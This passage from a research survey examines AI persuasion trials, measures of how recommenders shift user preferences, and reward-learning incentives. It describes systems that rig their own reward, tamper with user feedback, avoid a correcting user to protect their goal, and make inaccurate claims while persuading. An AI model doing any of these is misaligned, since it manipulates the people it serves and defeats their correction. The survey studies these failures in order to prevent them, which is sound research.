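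The model was most persuasive when instructed to supply facts and evidence, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when simply instructed to be as persuasive as possible. Across the instructions, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

Many of those claims were wrong. An automated check, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, the share of its claims rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers also estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, instruction and training would move people by 15.9 points and make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, six or seven of them inaccurate. The average chatbot in the experiments made between five and six claims, about one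 of them inaccurate.

The evidence suggests that the false claims were not what persuaded people. When the researchers told a Llama model to make things up, its accuracy fell slightly and it became no more persuasive. More likely, the false claims appear because a model that has to produce many facts runs out of true ones. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, point out that the chatbots in Lin and colleagues' trials also produced inaccurate claims, despite instructions to stick to facts. Chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates produced them more often.

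Lin and colleagues also instructed some chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. With these chatbots, the difference between the opposing groups fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland.

### Newer models and campaign advertisements

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with ordinary political advertising in two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, some Americans watched a 30-to-60-second campaign video in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state tuition at state colleges. Others discussed the policy with a chatbot that argued for it, and a placebo group watched an unrelated video. The campaign video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3.

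The comparison is weaker for the minimum wage because a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page. The researchers instead took the advertisement's effect from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the samples. This gave an estimate of 5.9 points for the advertisement, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots.

These figures are shares of people, so they aren't comparable with points on an opinion scale. Someone who moves from "neither agree nor disagree" to mild agreement counts as a full convert. The chatbot conversations also lasted longer than the advertisements, with a median of seven turns and 614 words. The comparison therefore shows which format has more effect per person, which a campaign might want to know, but not which has more effect per minute.

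The second experiment, in November 2025, tested newer models on people who disagreed with them. The share of people won over was higher than with the placebo by 18.7 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini 3 and 11.8 for Grok 4. Telling the models to use facts did not help overall. It seemed to help Claude and Grok, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Chen, Kalla and Le also suggest that forbidding facts, as Lin and colleagues did, may make a chatbot worse at conversation in general.

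### How much of the change lasts

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again a month after they had talked with GPT-4o. Between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained.

Lin and colleagues report that slightly more than a third of the American effect lasted for over a month. This result is less secure than it looks because they tested how well each person's change straight after the chat predicted that person's change at follow-up, taking the starting answer into account, rather than comparing the two groups at follow-up. A result of 1 would mean that the whole change lasted, and 0 that none did. They got 0.34, or 0.25 assuming that everyone who didn't return had gone back to their original opinion.

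The method can count a corrected answer as lasting persuasion. Suppose the slider runs from 0 (strong support for Harris) to 100 (strong support for Trump), and a mild Harris supporter carelessly sets it to 20 before the chat. After the chat, the person answers more carefully and chooses 35, then chooses 35 again a month later. The calculation records a 15-point change that lasted completely, even though the chatbot changed nothing. Lin and colleagues checked their method on simulated people who answer the first two surveys without error, so the check could not expose the problem.

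A direct comparison of the groups avoids this problem. By that measure, 26% of the original difference in candidate preference remained, or about three quarters of a point on the 100-point scale. The sample was too small to distinguish this from zero. People who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot were still 3 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris (0.4 to 5.5), but the two groups were equally likely to choose Trump.

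The British result is therefore the better evidence that some of the change lasts a month. Neither study followed people long enough to show whether it lasts a year.

### Signatures, donations and opinions

People can report an opinion on a slider without having to act on it. In the peer-review file for Lin and colleagues' paper, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Rand, 2025), a referee objected that the study hadn't measured any real behaviour, such as turnout or donations.

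Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured whether chatbots could persuade people to take political action. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, chatbots asked people to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive updates. The control group talked with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

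The chatbots raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The effects on money were smaller. In the first experiment, people gave 8 pence more of a bonus payment to the organisation behind the petition. They also clicked a little more in a tedious task that raised money for it, but that result depended heavily on the petition about child poverty.

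Opinions and signatures did not move together. The researchers compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment and eight persuasion strategies in the second. The versions that changed opinions most weren't the ones that collected most signatures (correlations of 0.05 and 0.18). With so few versions to compare, a moderate correlation could easily have gone undetected, but other results in the study also suggest that the two effects have different causes:

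- Where people reported learning more, their opinions had changed more, but they were no more likely to sign.
- The instruction to give facts about the issue was the best of the eight strategies at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points.
- Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while signing increased mostly among people who had.

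Much of the extra signing therefore came from people who already agreed but needed prompting. Their behaviour changed, probably without any change in their preferences. A company that scored its chatbot by signatures would see a large success, while a survey of what people want might show little change. The two scores could rank the same chatbots in opposite orders.

The American election trial showed a similar split. Talking with a chatbot that favoured their own candidate raised intention to vote by 2.6 points among Trump supporters and 2.4 points among Harris supporters, on a scale from 0 to 100. Talking with the other side's chatbot had no significant effect. In Canada, Lin and colleagues found no such effect on intention to vote overall.

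### Persuasion that people don't expect

People may resist a chatbot more if they know it is meant to persuade them. According to the supplement to Lin and colleagues' study, the instructions in the American trial described the AI as neutral and non-judgemental and the purpose as seeing how humans and AI interact. Participants learned only afterwards that the researchers had told the chatbots to persuade them. Nature Asia (2025) instead describes the participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments as aware that the AI would try to persuade them.

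A writing assistant can persuade much less obviously than a chatbot that argues for one candidate over three rounds, because its suggestions become part of the user's own text. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested phrases favouring one answer. The suggestions influenced what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

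Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others tested the same idea on other social issues in two experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*. Participants' opinions again moved towards the assistant's side. Most people didn't notice that the suggestions were biased, and warning them did not reduce the effect.

A developer might well score a writing assistant by the share of its suggestions that users accept. If users come to share the assistant's opinion, they will probably accept more of its later suggestions, and the score will rise. These experiments didn't test for this influence incentive, because no one trained the assistants on acceptance and each person used them for a single task.

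### One conversation as an agreement score

None of these studies calculated an agreement score, but we can convert the British result into one as an illustration. Suppose a model's position on a policy is 100, meaning full support, and define agreement as 100 minus the distance between the model's position and the person's opinion. A group with an average opinion of 50 then has an agreement score of 50. The starting average of 50 is invented, but the changes below come from Hackenburg and colleagues.

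| Point of measurement | Average opinion | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 50 | 50 |
| After an average conversation | 59.4 | 59.4 |
| A month later, if 40% of the change remains | 53.8 | 53.8 |
| After the most persuasive conversation | 65.9 | 65.9 |

As in the shopping example, a developer could also reach 59.4 by moving the model's position from 100 to 90.6 and leaving the users alone. The reported gain also depends on when the developer measures agreement. It is two and a half times as large right after the conversation as it is a month later.

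The gain is greater for people who start out opposed. If their average opinion is 30, an average conversation raises agreement to 45.2, and the most persuasive chatbot raises it to 56.5. In theory, a majority against the policy could become a narrow majority for it in under ten minutes.

### Why ordinary use may differ

The chatbots in these trials had instructions to persuade, unlike most chatbots. The results show what a model can do when instructed to persuade, but they are little evidence of how far an ordinary assistant moves people while answering questions about tax or dinner. The models described earlier that learned to flatter users after training on approval differ because they move towards what the user already thinks.

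Researchers also paid people to take part, whereas a campaign would have to find voters willing to discuss policy with a machine for nine minutes. One of Lin and colleagues' referees warned that those who agreed might be unusually open to its arguments. However, the British participants stayed far longer than their fee required. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues think the difficulty of getting people's attention will limit this kind of persuasion more than the difficulty of finding the right technique. Outside a survey, people also hear from the other side.

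People's opinions on a policy can change even when their values don't, because those opinions often depend on beliefs about what the policy would achieve. The chatbots worked largely by making claims about those effects. Someone who turns against a tax after hearing that it reduces employment may care about jobs exactly as much as before. If the claim was false, a correction might restore the original opinion.

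In the Massachusetts trial, among people with moderate views on psychedelics, the "vote yes" and "vote no" groups also ended up 8.9 points apart on whether drugs in general should be legal. Their views on cannabis differed by only 2.6 points, which could be chance. People have probably thought more about cannabis, which would make their views on it harder to change. The groups did not differ on whether states or the federal government should decide. The conversation seems to have changed related opinions but not people's general outlook on politics.

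### Repeated conversations

A single session may be the wrong test of AI persuasion, because many people use the same chatbot every day and it can renew an effect before it fades. Suppose a conversation moves a person by 9 points and 40% of the accumulated change remains after a month. With one such conversation a month, the person would be 12.6 points from their original opinion after the second, about 14 after the third, and never more than 15. Daily conversations could move the person further, but only if later ones worked as well as the first, and people may get bored with the argument.

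There is little evidence on the effect of repeated conversations. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian adults talked with the same model once a week for four weeks about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. After each conversation, they rated how strongly they still held their initial view and how far the chat had changed their mind. Most of those who were firmly convinced after the first session stayed that way, and large changes between sessions were rare.

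This is evidence against the idea that each conversation pushes people further, but not against persuasion itself. People first rated their conviction after the first conversation, so any change during that conversation was not measured. The study also had no group without a chatbot, and it relied on people's own judgments of how far their opinions had changed. This design cannot establish the title's claim that models can persuade "only" susceptible people.

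People who trusted AI more reported larger changes of opinion. An exploratory analysis of Lin and colleagues' Canadian trial also found larger effects among people who trusted AI more. If trust also leads people to use chatbots more, the heaviest users may be easier to persuade than the average trial participant.

The longer chatbot trials described earlier did not test whether a model could persuade people to adopt a political position. A trial that did would need a control group, ratings before the first conversation and after the last, and a follow-up some months later. It would also need chatbots that had not been instructed to persuade, since those are the ones most people talk to every day.

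## Scoring against the preferences users would otherwise have had

The persuasion trials could measure how far a chatbot changed people's views because a control group showed what people thought without it. A company about to release a new recommender has no control group. In their 2022 paper on preference shifts, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose simulating one. They would forecast how users' preferences would shift under the new recommender, compare those shifts with ones they regard as safe, and train the recommender to avoid any others. In a conference talk, Carroll and colleagues illustrated the idea with readers whose tastes move along a scale from dry journalism to sensationalised news.

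### Learning how preferences move

The method starts from a log of what past recommenders showed each user and what the user picked. It describes each item with a list of numbers, which might stand for how much politics and sport it contains, and each user's preferences with a matching list. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the item's value to the user, which the paper calls engagement.

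The log doesn't record preferences, so the researchers have to assume a rule that links preferences to choices. They use the standard conditional logit model, in which an item's chance of being picked is proportional to e^(β × engagement). A higher β means people pick what they like best more consistently. If a user chooses between two items with engagement values of 0.9 and 0.5, they pick the first 60% of the time when β is 1 and 83% when β is 4.

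Next, they train a neural network to predict each user's next choice. The network must first estimate the user's current preferences, and the choice rule then turns that estimate into a prediction. If the rule is right and the predictions are good, the estimate should be a reasonable guess at what the user wanted.

To test a new recommender, the researchers give the network a user's history and let the recommender select a list of items. The network simulates a choice from the list and adds it to the history, and the recommender selects the next list. Repeating this many times forecasts how the user's preferences would change, without showing anything to a real person. The simulations by Krueger and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh and Evans used handwritten rules for how users change. Here the network learns that rule from data, and the researchers assume only the choice rule.

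### The two baselines

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues list a few preference changes they are willing to trust, which they call "safe shifts", and measure how far a recommender departs from them. They don't try to define which changes are good.

The first baseline is the user's initial preferences, so any change counts as unsafe. The paper calls this "very crude", because people change anyway and a recommender scored only against this baseline would be rewarded for keeping them as they were.

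The second baseline is natural drift. Ideally, this would be how preferences change in a user who can see everything available and fully controls that change. Nobody can collect data on such a user, so the researchers instead use a recommender that shows a random sample of the catalogue whatever the user does. They regard this as an approximation to having no recommender.

### The distance formula

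At step t, let xₜ be the item the user picks under the new recommender, uₜ the user's preferences under that recommender, and bₜ the baseline preferences. The distance between the two paths is

distance = Σ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · bₜ]

where E is an average over simulated runs. Each term is the item's value to the user as they now are, minus its value to the user they would otherwise have been.

Suppose the item is (1, 0), all politics and no sport. Under the recommender, the user's preferences have become (0.9, 0.1), while the baseline is (0.5, 0.5). The item is worth 0.9 to the user now (1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1) and 0.5 by the baseline, so 0.4 of the engagement at that step comes from the shift. After ten such steps, the engagement score would be 9 and the distance would be 4.

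The measured distance depends on the baseline. If this user started at (0.5, 0.5) but would have drifted to (0.8, 0.2) with a random feed, the distance per step is 0.4 from their initial preferences and only 0.1 from natural drift.

The formula can also miss a shift, because it counts only preferences that affect the value of the items people pick. If the recommender left the user's interest in politics at 0.5 but cut their interest in sport from 0.5 to 0.1, a politics item would still be worth 0.5, so the distance would be zero. The paper notes that other measures of distance could easily replace this one.

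For training, the researchers use engagement minus a multiple of each distance. This simplifies to a weighted sum of the value of the same items under three sets of preferences: the user's current ones, their initial ones and those they would have had through natural drift. All three had equal weight in the experiments.

In the example, if both baselines are (0.5, 0.5), the politics item scores 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.9 after the shift. If the recommender instead leaves the user alone and offers an item that mixes the two subjects, (0.7, 0.7), it scores 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 2.1. Changing the user therefore gives higher engagement (0.9 against 0.7) but a lower combined score.

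### What happened in simulation

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested all this on simulated users, because checking an estimate of preferences requires knowing the true ones. They represented preferences as directions on a circle and started the users at around 130°. The consistency of users' choices peaked at two points, with a lower peak at 80° (β = 1) and a higher one at 270° (β = 4).

A recommender scores higher with users who choose consistently. Under the paper's choice rule, a user at 270° with an evenly mixed feed picks items worth 0.86 on average, out of a possible 1, compared with 0.45 for a user at 80°. The simulated users also gradually adopted preferences that they expected their feed to satisfy, under a rule adapted from economics. With a random feed, most drifted towards 80°, so a recommender could gain by pushing them to 270° instead.

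The table gives totals for each simulated user, averaged over 1,000 runs. The last column is the second column minus the fourth. A long-horizon recommender is trained to maximise the total over all the steps, and a short-horizon one is trained only on the next choice.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural drift | Distance from natural drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
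| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 8.58 |
| Short-horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 3.70 |
| Short-horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 0.71 |

The unpenalised long-horizon recommender got the most engagement and gathered users into one small region of the circle. The items they picked scored below zero on the preferences they would otherwise have had. The short-horizon recommender pushed users in the same direction more weakly, although its training didn't account for later steps. Avoiding long-term training therefore reduced the shift but didn't prevent it.

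The penalty almost eliminated the long-horizon recommender's distance from natural drift. The paper calls the loss in engagement slight, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a 30% drop. The loss is only 8% compared with the ordinary short-horizon recommender, so how much engagement a platform would lose by adopting the penalty would depend a good deal on which recommender it already uses.

The paper also adds the three values and reports that the penalised long-horizon recommender scores 16.05, against 6.33 without the penalty. This is weak evidence that the penalised version is better for users, because the researchers trained it to maximise that sum. The result does show that a recommender can learn to score well on all three at once. The researchers acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to change users, which it might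 not do on every platform.

### How much of the shift the learned model detected

The researchers trained and scored the recommenders in the table using the simulated users' true preferences. A company would have only the learned model, so the researchers repeated the work with a network trained on 7,500 simulated histories of ten choices each.

The network estimated preferences in histories outside its training data about as well as a calculation based on exactly how the users changed. It also forecast drift under a random feed well. This might be harder in practice, because half of the logs came from a recommender that showed an evenly mixed feed 80% of the time. A platform that personalises nearly everything would have far less data of that kind.

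The network was less accurate about the recommender that changed people most. The true distance from natural drift for the unpenalised long-horizon recommender was 8.58, but the published estimates imply a distance of only 3.53. For the penalised version, the true distance was 0.71 and the estimate was 1.54. The network ranked the two correctly, which is the result the paper emphasises and is enough for a company choosing between them. But a company that reviewed only recommenders with an estimated distance above 5 would have released the unpenalised one without review.

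Training a penalised recommender entirely on the network's simulated users worked well. When the researchers checked the recommender against the true preferences, its distance from natural drift was 1.05, compared with 8.23 for one trained the same way without the penalty.

### The lack of tests on real users

There appears to be no published test of this measure on real users, and one reason may be that researchers lack access. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that almost all popular platforms keep their recommenders secret, which makes them difficult or impossible for outsiders to study, and that companies face perverse incentives when it comes to demonstrating manipulation.

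Some later work resembles parts of the method. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) uses Amazon book ratings to examine whether Amazon's recommender has made it harder over time for people to change their preferences. It does not measure distance to a baseline, and its author had only a biased fraction of the data that Amazon's system uses.

In a newer variant of the first step, language models simulate the users. In *SimUSER* (2025), a recommender showed 50 simulated users only action and horror films. They began to rate those genres higher, particularly after more than 20 pages of recommendations. Real people also tend to like things more after repeated exposure, so the simulation reproduced a known effect, but this doesn't show that it could predict how much a particular group of people would change.

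Platforms can run the experiments needed to check such models. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) tested a model of how Netflix users choose by randomly changing which kinds of titles the service recommended, with about a million users in each of eight groups for five weeks. The experiment measured how recommendations affect what people watch, and a test of the 2022 proposal would also have to measure what people had come to prefer.

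### Reading preferences from choices

The whole method depends on the assumed choice rule, and different preferences can lead to the same choices. Suppose a user picks a politics item over a sport item 60% of the time. If β is 1, politics is worth 0.4 more to this user than sport. If β is 4, it is worth 0.1 more.

The same ambiguity affects changes over time. If the user later picks politics 83% of the time, their preference for it may have quadrupled, from 0.4 to 1.6. Or it may have stayed at 0.4 while the user became more consistent, with β rising from 1 to 4. The log would be identical in both cases, even though the user's preference changed only in the first.

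Carroll, Dragan and colleagues reply that some assumption of this kind is almost unavoidable, and that earlier simulations assumed far more. When they gave the network a moderately wrong choice rule, its estimates held up fairly well, though a larger error made them worse. The wrong rule also predicted choices less accurately, so researchers could notice the problem and try another rule. This check is useful when rules predict different choices, but it can't help with the user above, because both explanations predict the same choices. They concede that the correct preferences may sometimes be impossible to identify.

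A single rule may also suit some people much better than others. In *From Monolith to Mosaic*, Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025) compared 14 simple choice rules with the real histories of 2,461 people who rated films between 2008 and 2010. No rule was the best match for more than about 26% of them, but the differences between rules were often small. With one common recommender, average agreement between the simulated and real mix of genres ranged only from 0.84 to 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the rules depended on an item's position in the list, so the study didn't test the logit rule that Carroll, Dragan and colleagues used. Its results suggest that forecasts for a whole population will be more reliable than forecasts for one person.

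Logs also contain little about tastes that the old feed never served. On the Chinese video platform with the bedtime campaign, Luo and colleagues attributed the lasting rise in viewing mainly to the recommender having learned what people already liked. A network trained on the same logs might wrongly count this improvement as a shift in people's tastes.

### What a random feed does to people

A random feed influences people too, because it shows them things they would never have looked for. What it shows depends on the catalogue. If two thirds of a platform's videos are sensational, about two thirds of a random feed will be too, and "natural" drift will partly reflect what the platform has encouraged people to upload.

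*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) studies an experiment on an Indian video platform, which it calls TipTop. From February to December 2023, the platform replaced the personalised feed of about two million randomly chosen users with a nearly random one, selecting posts without regard to their tastes. Kalra analysed 231,814 active users who read Hindi, including a control group that kept the normal algorithm.

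Over the first month, users with the random feed saw 27% fewer "toxic" posts, a category that covers abusive content and, on this platform, many attacks on Muslims. But those who had previously seen the least toxic content saw more of it, about 13 posts instead of 10. Because the random feed added hostile material for these users, it is a poor guide to what their experience would have been without a recommender.

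Time spent on TipTop also fell by 35%, and users who had seen the most toxic content reported spending more time on other platforms. Anyone who measured natural drift this way would partly be measuring the influence of TipTop's competitors. The simulation by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues avoids this problem only because its simulated users had to pick something from every list and couldn't leave.

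They argue that random selection removes the recommender's own agency, even if it doesn't remove all influence. This defence is reasonable, because a random feed takes no account of how a user responds and so can't learn that showing one thing today will produce more clicks next week. The distance from a random feed is a useful measure of what personalisation adds, but it shouldn't be read as the platform's total effect on anyone.

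In a survey of more than 8,000 users after the experiment, Kalra found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups, and could rule out differences of five percentage points or more. A measure covering only those attitudes would probably have flagged little on TipTop. However, all the participants had used the personalised feed before the experiment. On X, switching the algorithm off didn't reverse the change in opinion that came with switching it on, and attitudes that TipTop's algorithm had already shaped might likewise have survived the random feed.

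### Users with no clean starting point

The simulation has a similar difficulty with existing users. If it starts from their current preferences, both baselines include any changes the old recommender has already caused. If the old recommender had pushed someone to an extreme, the simulation would use that extreme as their starting point, and a new recommender that kept them there would look safe.

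Carroll, Dragan and colleagues recognise this and offer a second procedure. One network uses a user's recorded choices to estimate their preferences when they joined. Another simulates how those preferences would have developed if the user had seen a random feed from the first day. The results were somewhat less accurate than the ordinary forecasts, partly because any error in the initial estimate carries through the simulation.

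The procedure can go back only as far as the platform's first record of a person. Someone who joins after ten years on other social media has "initial" preferences that other recommenders helped to form. That may not matter much for judging what this platform adds, but it matters more if someone treats initial preferences as the person's authentic ones, which the method does not justify.

A platform could get better evidence by giving a small random sample of new users a random feed from the day they join, and periodically asking both them and other new users what they prefer. The lost revenue might be modest. Kalra estimates that giving all of TipTop's users a random feed would have cost about 4 million rupees (roughly $48,000) in advertising in the first month, which implies about $500 for 1% of users. Most platforms would lose more, because TipTop charges advertisers less than one US cent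 per thousand views. Some of the new users would also leave.

### Welcome changes

The distance formula does not distinguish a change that a person is glad of from one they would resent. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a six-week experiment in which Spotify users tried a tool for exploring music, and the recommendations had some lasting effect on their listening profiles. People who use such a tool may well want to develop new tastes. If it helped them do so, the formula would count the change as a departure from safety under either baseline.

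Ashton and Franklin make this objection. They call the reasoning behind the 2022 proposal "promising" but the execution "lacking", and argue that only meta-preferences (people's preferences about their own preferences) can distinguish welcome shifts from unwelcome ones. Even an accurate forecast of a recommender's effects doesn't contain that information.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because natural drift can be bad for people. A user might drift into conspiracy theories with a random feed, and a recommender that supplied them at the same rate would have a distance of zero. In a later paper, Carroll, Foote and colleagues accept that natural drift isn't guaranteed to be good, and that training a system to serve it means giving up on helping people do better.

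The 2022 paper's main reply is that a large distance means a recommender warrants "more investigation", not that the shift is bad. The researchers expect false alarms because no list of safe shifts will be complete, and they would rather investigate some harmless recommenders than release a harmful one. This works as a defence of using the measure as an alarm. Investigators could ask a sample of the Spotify users whether they liked how their tastes had changed, and release the tool if they did.

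The reply is much weaker when the same measure becomes a training penalty, because nobody investigates the shifts during training. Each unit of distance lowers the recommender's score, whether it comes from a listener who has discovered jazz or a reader who has lost patience with dry journalism. The researchers describe the penalty as deliberately risk-averse. A company can reduce its weight, but that also reduces the penalty for unwelcome shifts by the same amount.

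## Reward learning that the system cannot steer

Under a penalty on preference shifts, a system still gains from influencing people, but the penalty counts against that gain. Other proposals remove the gain, so that changing people does not raise the system's score. Most of them come from research on reward learning, in which a system uses people's answers or behaviour to infer which reward function to maximise. If the system can influence people while it is still learning from them, it may be able to choose its own goal.

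### Dinner with and without an advert

Suppose a kitchen system serves one meal to a diner who is equally likely to want pasta or salad. The right meal is worth 9 points to the diner if it is pasta and 3 if it is salad, and the wrong meal is worth 0. The score depends on what the diner says.

If the system asks each diner what they want and serves it, its average score is (9 + 3) / 2 = 6. If it first shows an advert that makes everyone answer "pasta", it always serves pasta and scores 9. The advert raises the average by three points, although half the diners would otherwise have asked for salad.

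*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines a learning process as a rule that takes the full record of what a system did and observed, and gives each candidate reward function a probability. The expected reward function is the sum of the candidates, each weighted by its probability.

- A process is riggable if the expected reward function, averaged over everything that might happen, depends on the system's policy. In the kitchen, asking gives half pasta and half salad, while the advert gives all pasta.
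- A process is unriggable if that average is the same for every policy.
- A process is uninfluenceable if facts outside the system's control fix the probability of each reward function. The system's actions can then reveal the goal but not alter it.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because learning a fact can't shift expectations in a predictable direction. But an unriggable process can still be influenced. In one of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides which side a chess program plays, and the program earns a reward if that side wins. Before the toss, the program can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded when its own side loses. The process is still unriggable, because white and black remain equally likely to be the side whose win is rewarded. The program should make the swap anyway, since losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

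In a second example, a child chooses between banking and medicine by asking one parent. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, the choice of parent doesn't change the odds, but it decides the outcome whenever the parents disagree. Armstrong and colleagues simulated this with the father standing nearer. The program asked him and earned an apparent average reward of 5.2. The researchers had defined the mother's answer as correct, and by that standard the program averaged 2.45, compared with 5.0 for a program that always asked her. A household assistant that consulted whoever was easiest to reach could make the same mistake.

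Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible worlds is large enough, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one that leads to the same best behaviour. This offers limited reassurance, because the constructed goals can be ones nobody recommended. In the career example, they include one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's, which neither parent recommended. The best behaviour is also unchanged, so the chess program would still lose on purpose.

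### Doing worse by every goal

Rigging can also lead a system to choose an option that is worse no matter what the person wanted. Suppose the advert delays dinner, which takes 1 point off any meal. If the system doesn't ask, it gives each goal half the weight.

| Strategy | Value if the goal is pasta | Value if the goal is salad | System's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the advert, then serve pasta | 8 | −1 | 8 |
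| Serve pasta at once | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |

Serving pasta at once scores one point higher under either goal, but the system shows the advert first. It does this because it is scored only on the goal it ends up with, and the advert ensures that this is the valuable one. Asking would become the better strategy only if the delay lowered the score by almost 3 points.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that no unriggable process has this fault. For every riggable process, however, the values assigned to the candidate goals can be changed so that the best strategy is certain to do worse than some other strategy by every one of those goals. The values in a particular case may be harmless, but a riggable process doesn't rule the fault out.

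A system can also rig its goal by staying ignorant. In another version of the career simulation, both parents would say "doctor", which is worth 1 point, while banking is worth 10. The program pursued banking without asking either parent. It assumed a 50% chance that banking was the right goal, so it credited itself with 4.9 points. Under the goal that either parent would have named, it earned −0.1.

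### The answer the diner would have given

Armstrong and colleagues propose scoring the system against what it would have learned under a fixed default policy. In their example, a system that must maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope in an hour's time can write the note itself. It gains nothing by doing this if it must instead maximise the reward that someone would have written had nobody switched it on. This construction makes any learning process uninfluenceable.

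In the kitchen example, the score would use the answer the diner would have given without the advert. Everyone who sees the advert says "pasta", so the answer no longer shows who wanted salad. The system's best guess is pasta, which is right half the time and scores 4.5. Asking still scores 6, so it is the better choice.

### Cutting one path to the reward

In a diagram of the kitchen example, two routes lead from the system's action to its score. The first runs through the meal, so the system can raise its score by cooking what the diner wants. The second, which the remedy removes, runs through the diner's preference, so the system can also raise its score by changing what the diner wants.

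Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose training a system only on the effects its actions have through acceptable routes. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action, and give political beliefs as a possible example. To calculate the reward for an action, the training procedure replaces the delicate part's actual value with the value it would have had under a default action. The action may still change a person's beliefs, but that change no longer affects the reward.

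The designer can estimate that value by simulating a default policy, assuming a rule for how people change, or keeping the starting value. These estimates resemble the baselines for measuring preference shifts, but here the designer uses them to calculate the reward. *Agent Incentives* (2021) describes a simple version in which a recommender is rewarded for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks.

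A comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) gives a case where this works. A website suggests five posts in turn, and a visitor who ignores one leaves. The visitor has a 50% chance of clicking on each cat post they are shown. They have only a 40% chance of clicking on a first panda post, but reading it makes them certain to click on every later one. Five cat posts bring 0.97 clicks on average, and five panda posts bring 2. If the visitor's opinion of pandas stayed at its starting value, the panda posts would bring only 0.66 clicks, so a recommender trained under that assumption shows cats.

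Farquhar and colleagues illustrate such a system with a robot fetching ice cream. The long route earns 1 point because the ice cream melts. The short route earns 10, but a person standing beside a river blocks it. A robot trained in the ordinary way pushes the person into the river. A robot trained with the person's position held fixed takes the long route, but if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short one. This training removes the robot's incentive to use the person as a means to more points, but gives it no incentive to keep the person safe.

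They also applied the method to the simulated news service of Krueger and colleagues, treating readers' interests as delicate but allowing the system to influence their loyalty to the service. Interests drifted less than under ordinary population-based training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. Rotating recommenders between groups of readers, as Krueger and colleagues had tried, slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it.

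### Tampering with feedback

The kitchen's advert is an example of feedback tampering, which the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) defines as influencing the users who train a learned reward model. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies it in a grid world where a robot should collect diamonds, but its initial reward function wrongly favours rocks. The user corrects the error if the robot walks past them, but the robot can also avoid the user or step on tiles that change its reward function directly. An ordinary learner changes its reward function so that rocks and diamonds both earn points, then collects both.

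One solution is for the robot to judge all future outcomes by its present reward function, so that it gains nothing from installing an easier one. This can backfire if the robot takes into account that its goal may change, because it then has a reason to protect its present goal, so it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it instead plans as though its present goal will last, it neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and ends up collecting diamonds.

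Another solution treats feedback purely as evidence about a goal that the system cannot alter. A kitchen built this way would give less weight to "pasta" when it followed an advert. The designer has to specify how much less, because the system never observes the true goal and so can't learn this from data. Suppose the designer's model treats "pasta" after the advert as correct with probability q. Showing the advert and serving pasta then scores 9q, which beats asking whenever q is above two thirds. If the designer underestimates the advert's influence and sets q above that threshold, the system again has a reason to show the advert.

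Everitt and colleagues point out two further dangers. The first is that a system may pursue information too aggressively. In the kitchen example, learning the diner's wish raises the score from 4.5 to 6, so the system would give up as much as 1.5 points to learn it, and would ignore any distress that the score leaves out. Their own example is a system that forcefully interrogates its user.

The second danger is lock-in, where the system may ignore a real change of mind. If the system's own cooking leads a diner who preferred salad to love pasta, a score based on what the diner would have said without that cooking still rewards serving salad.

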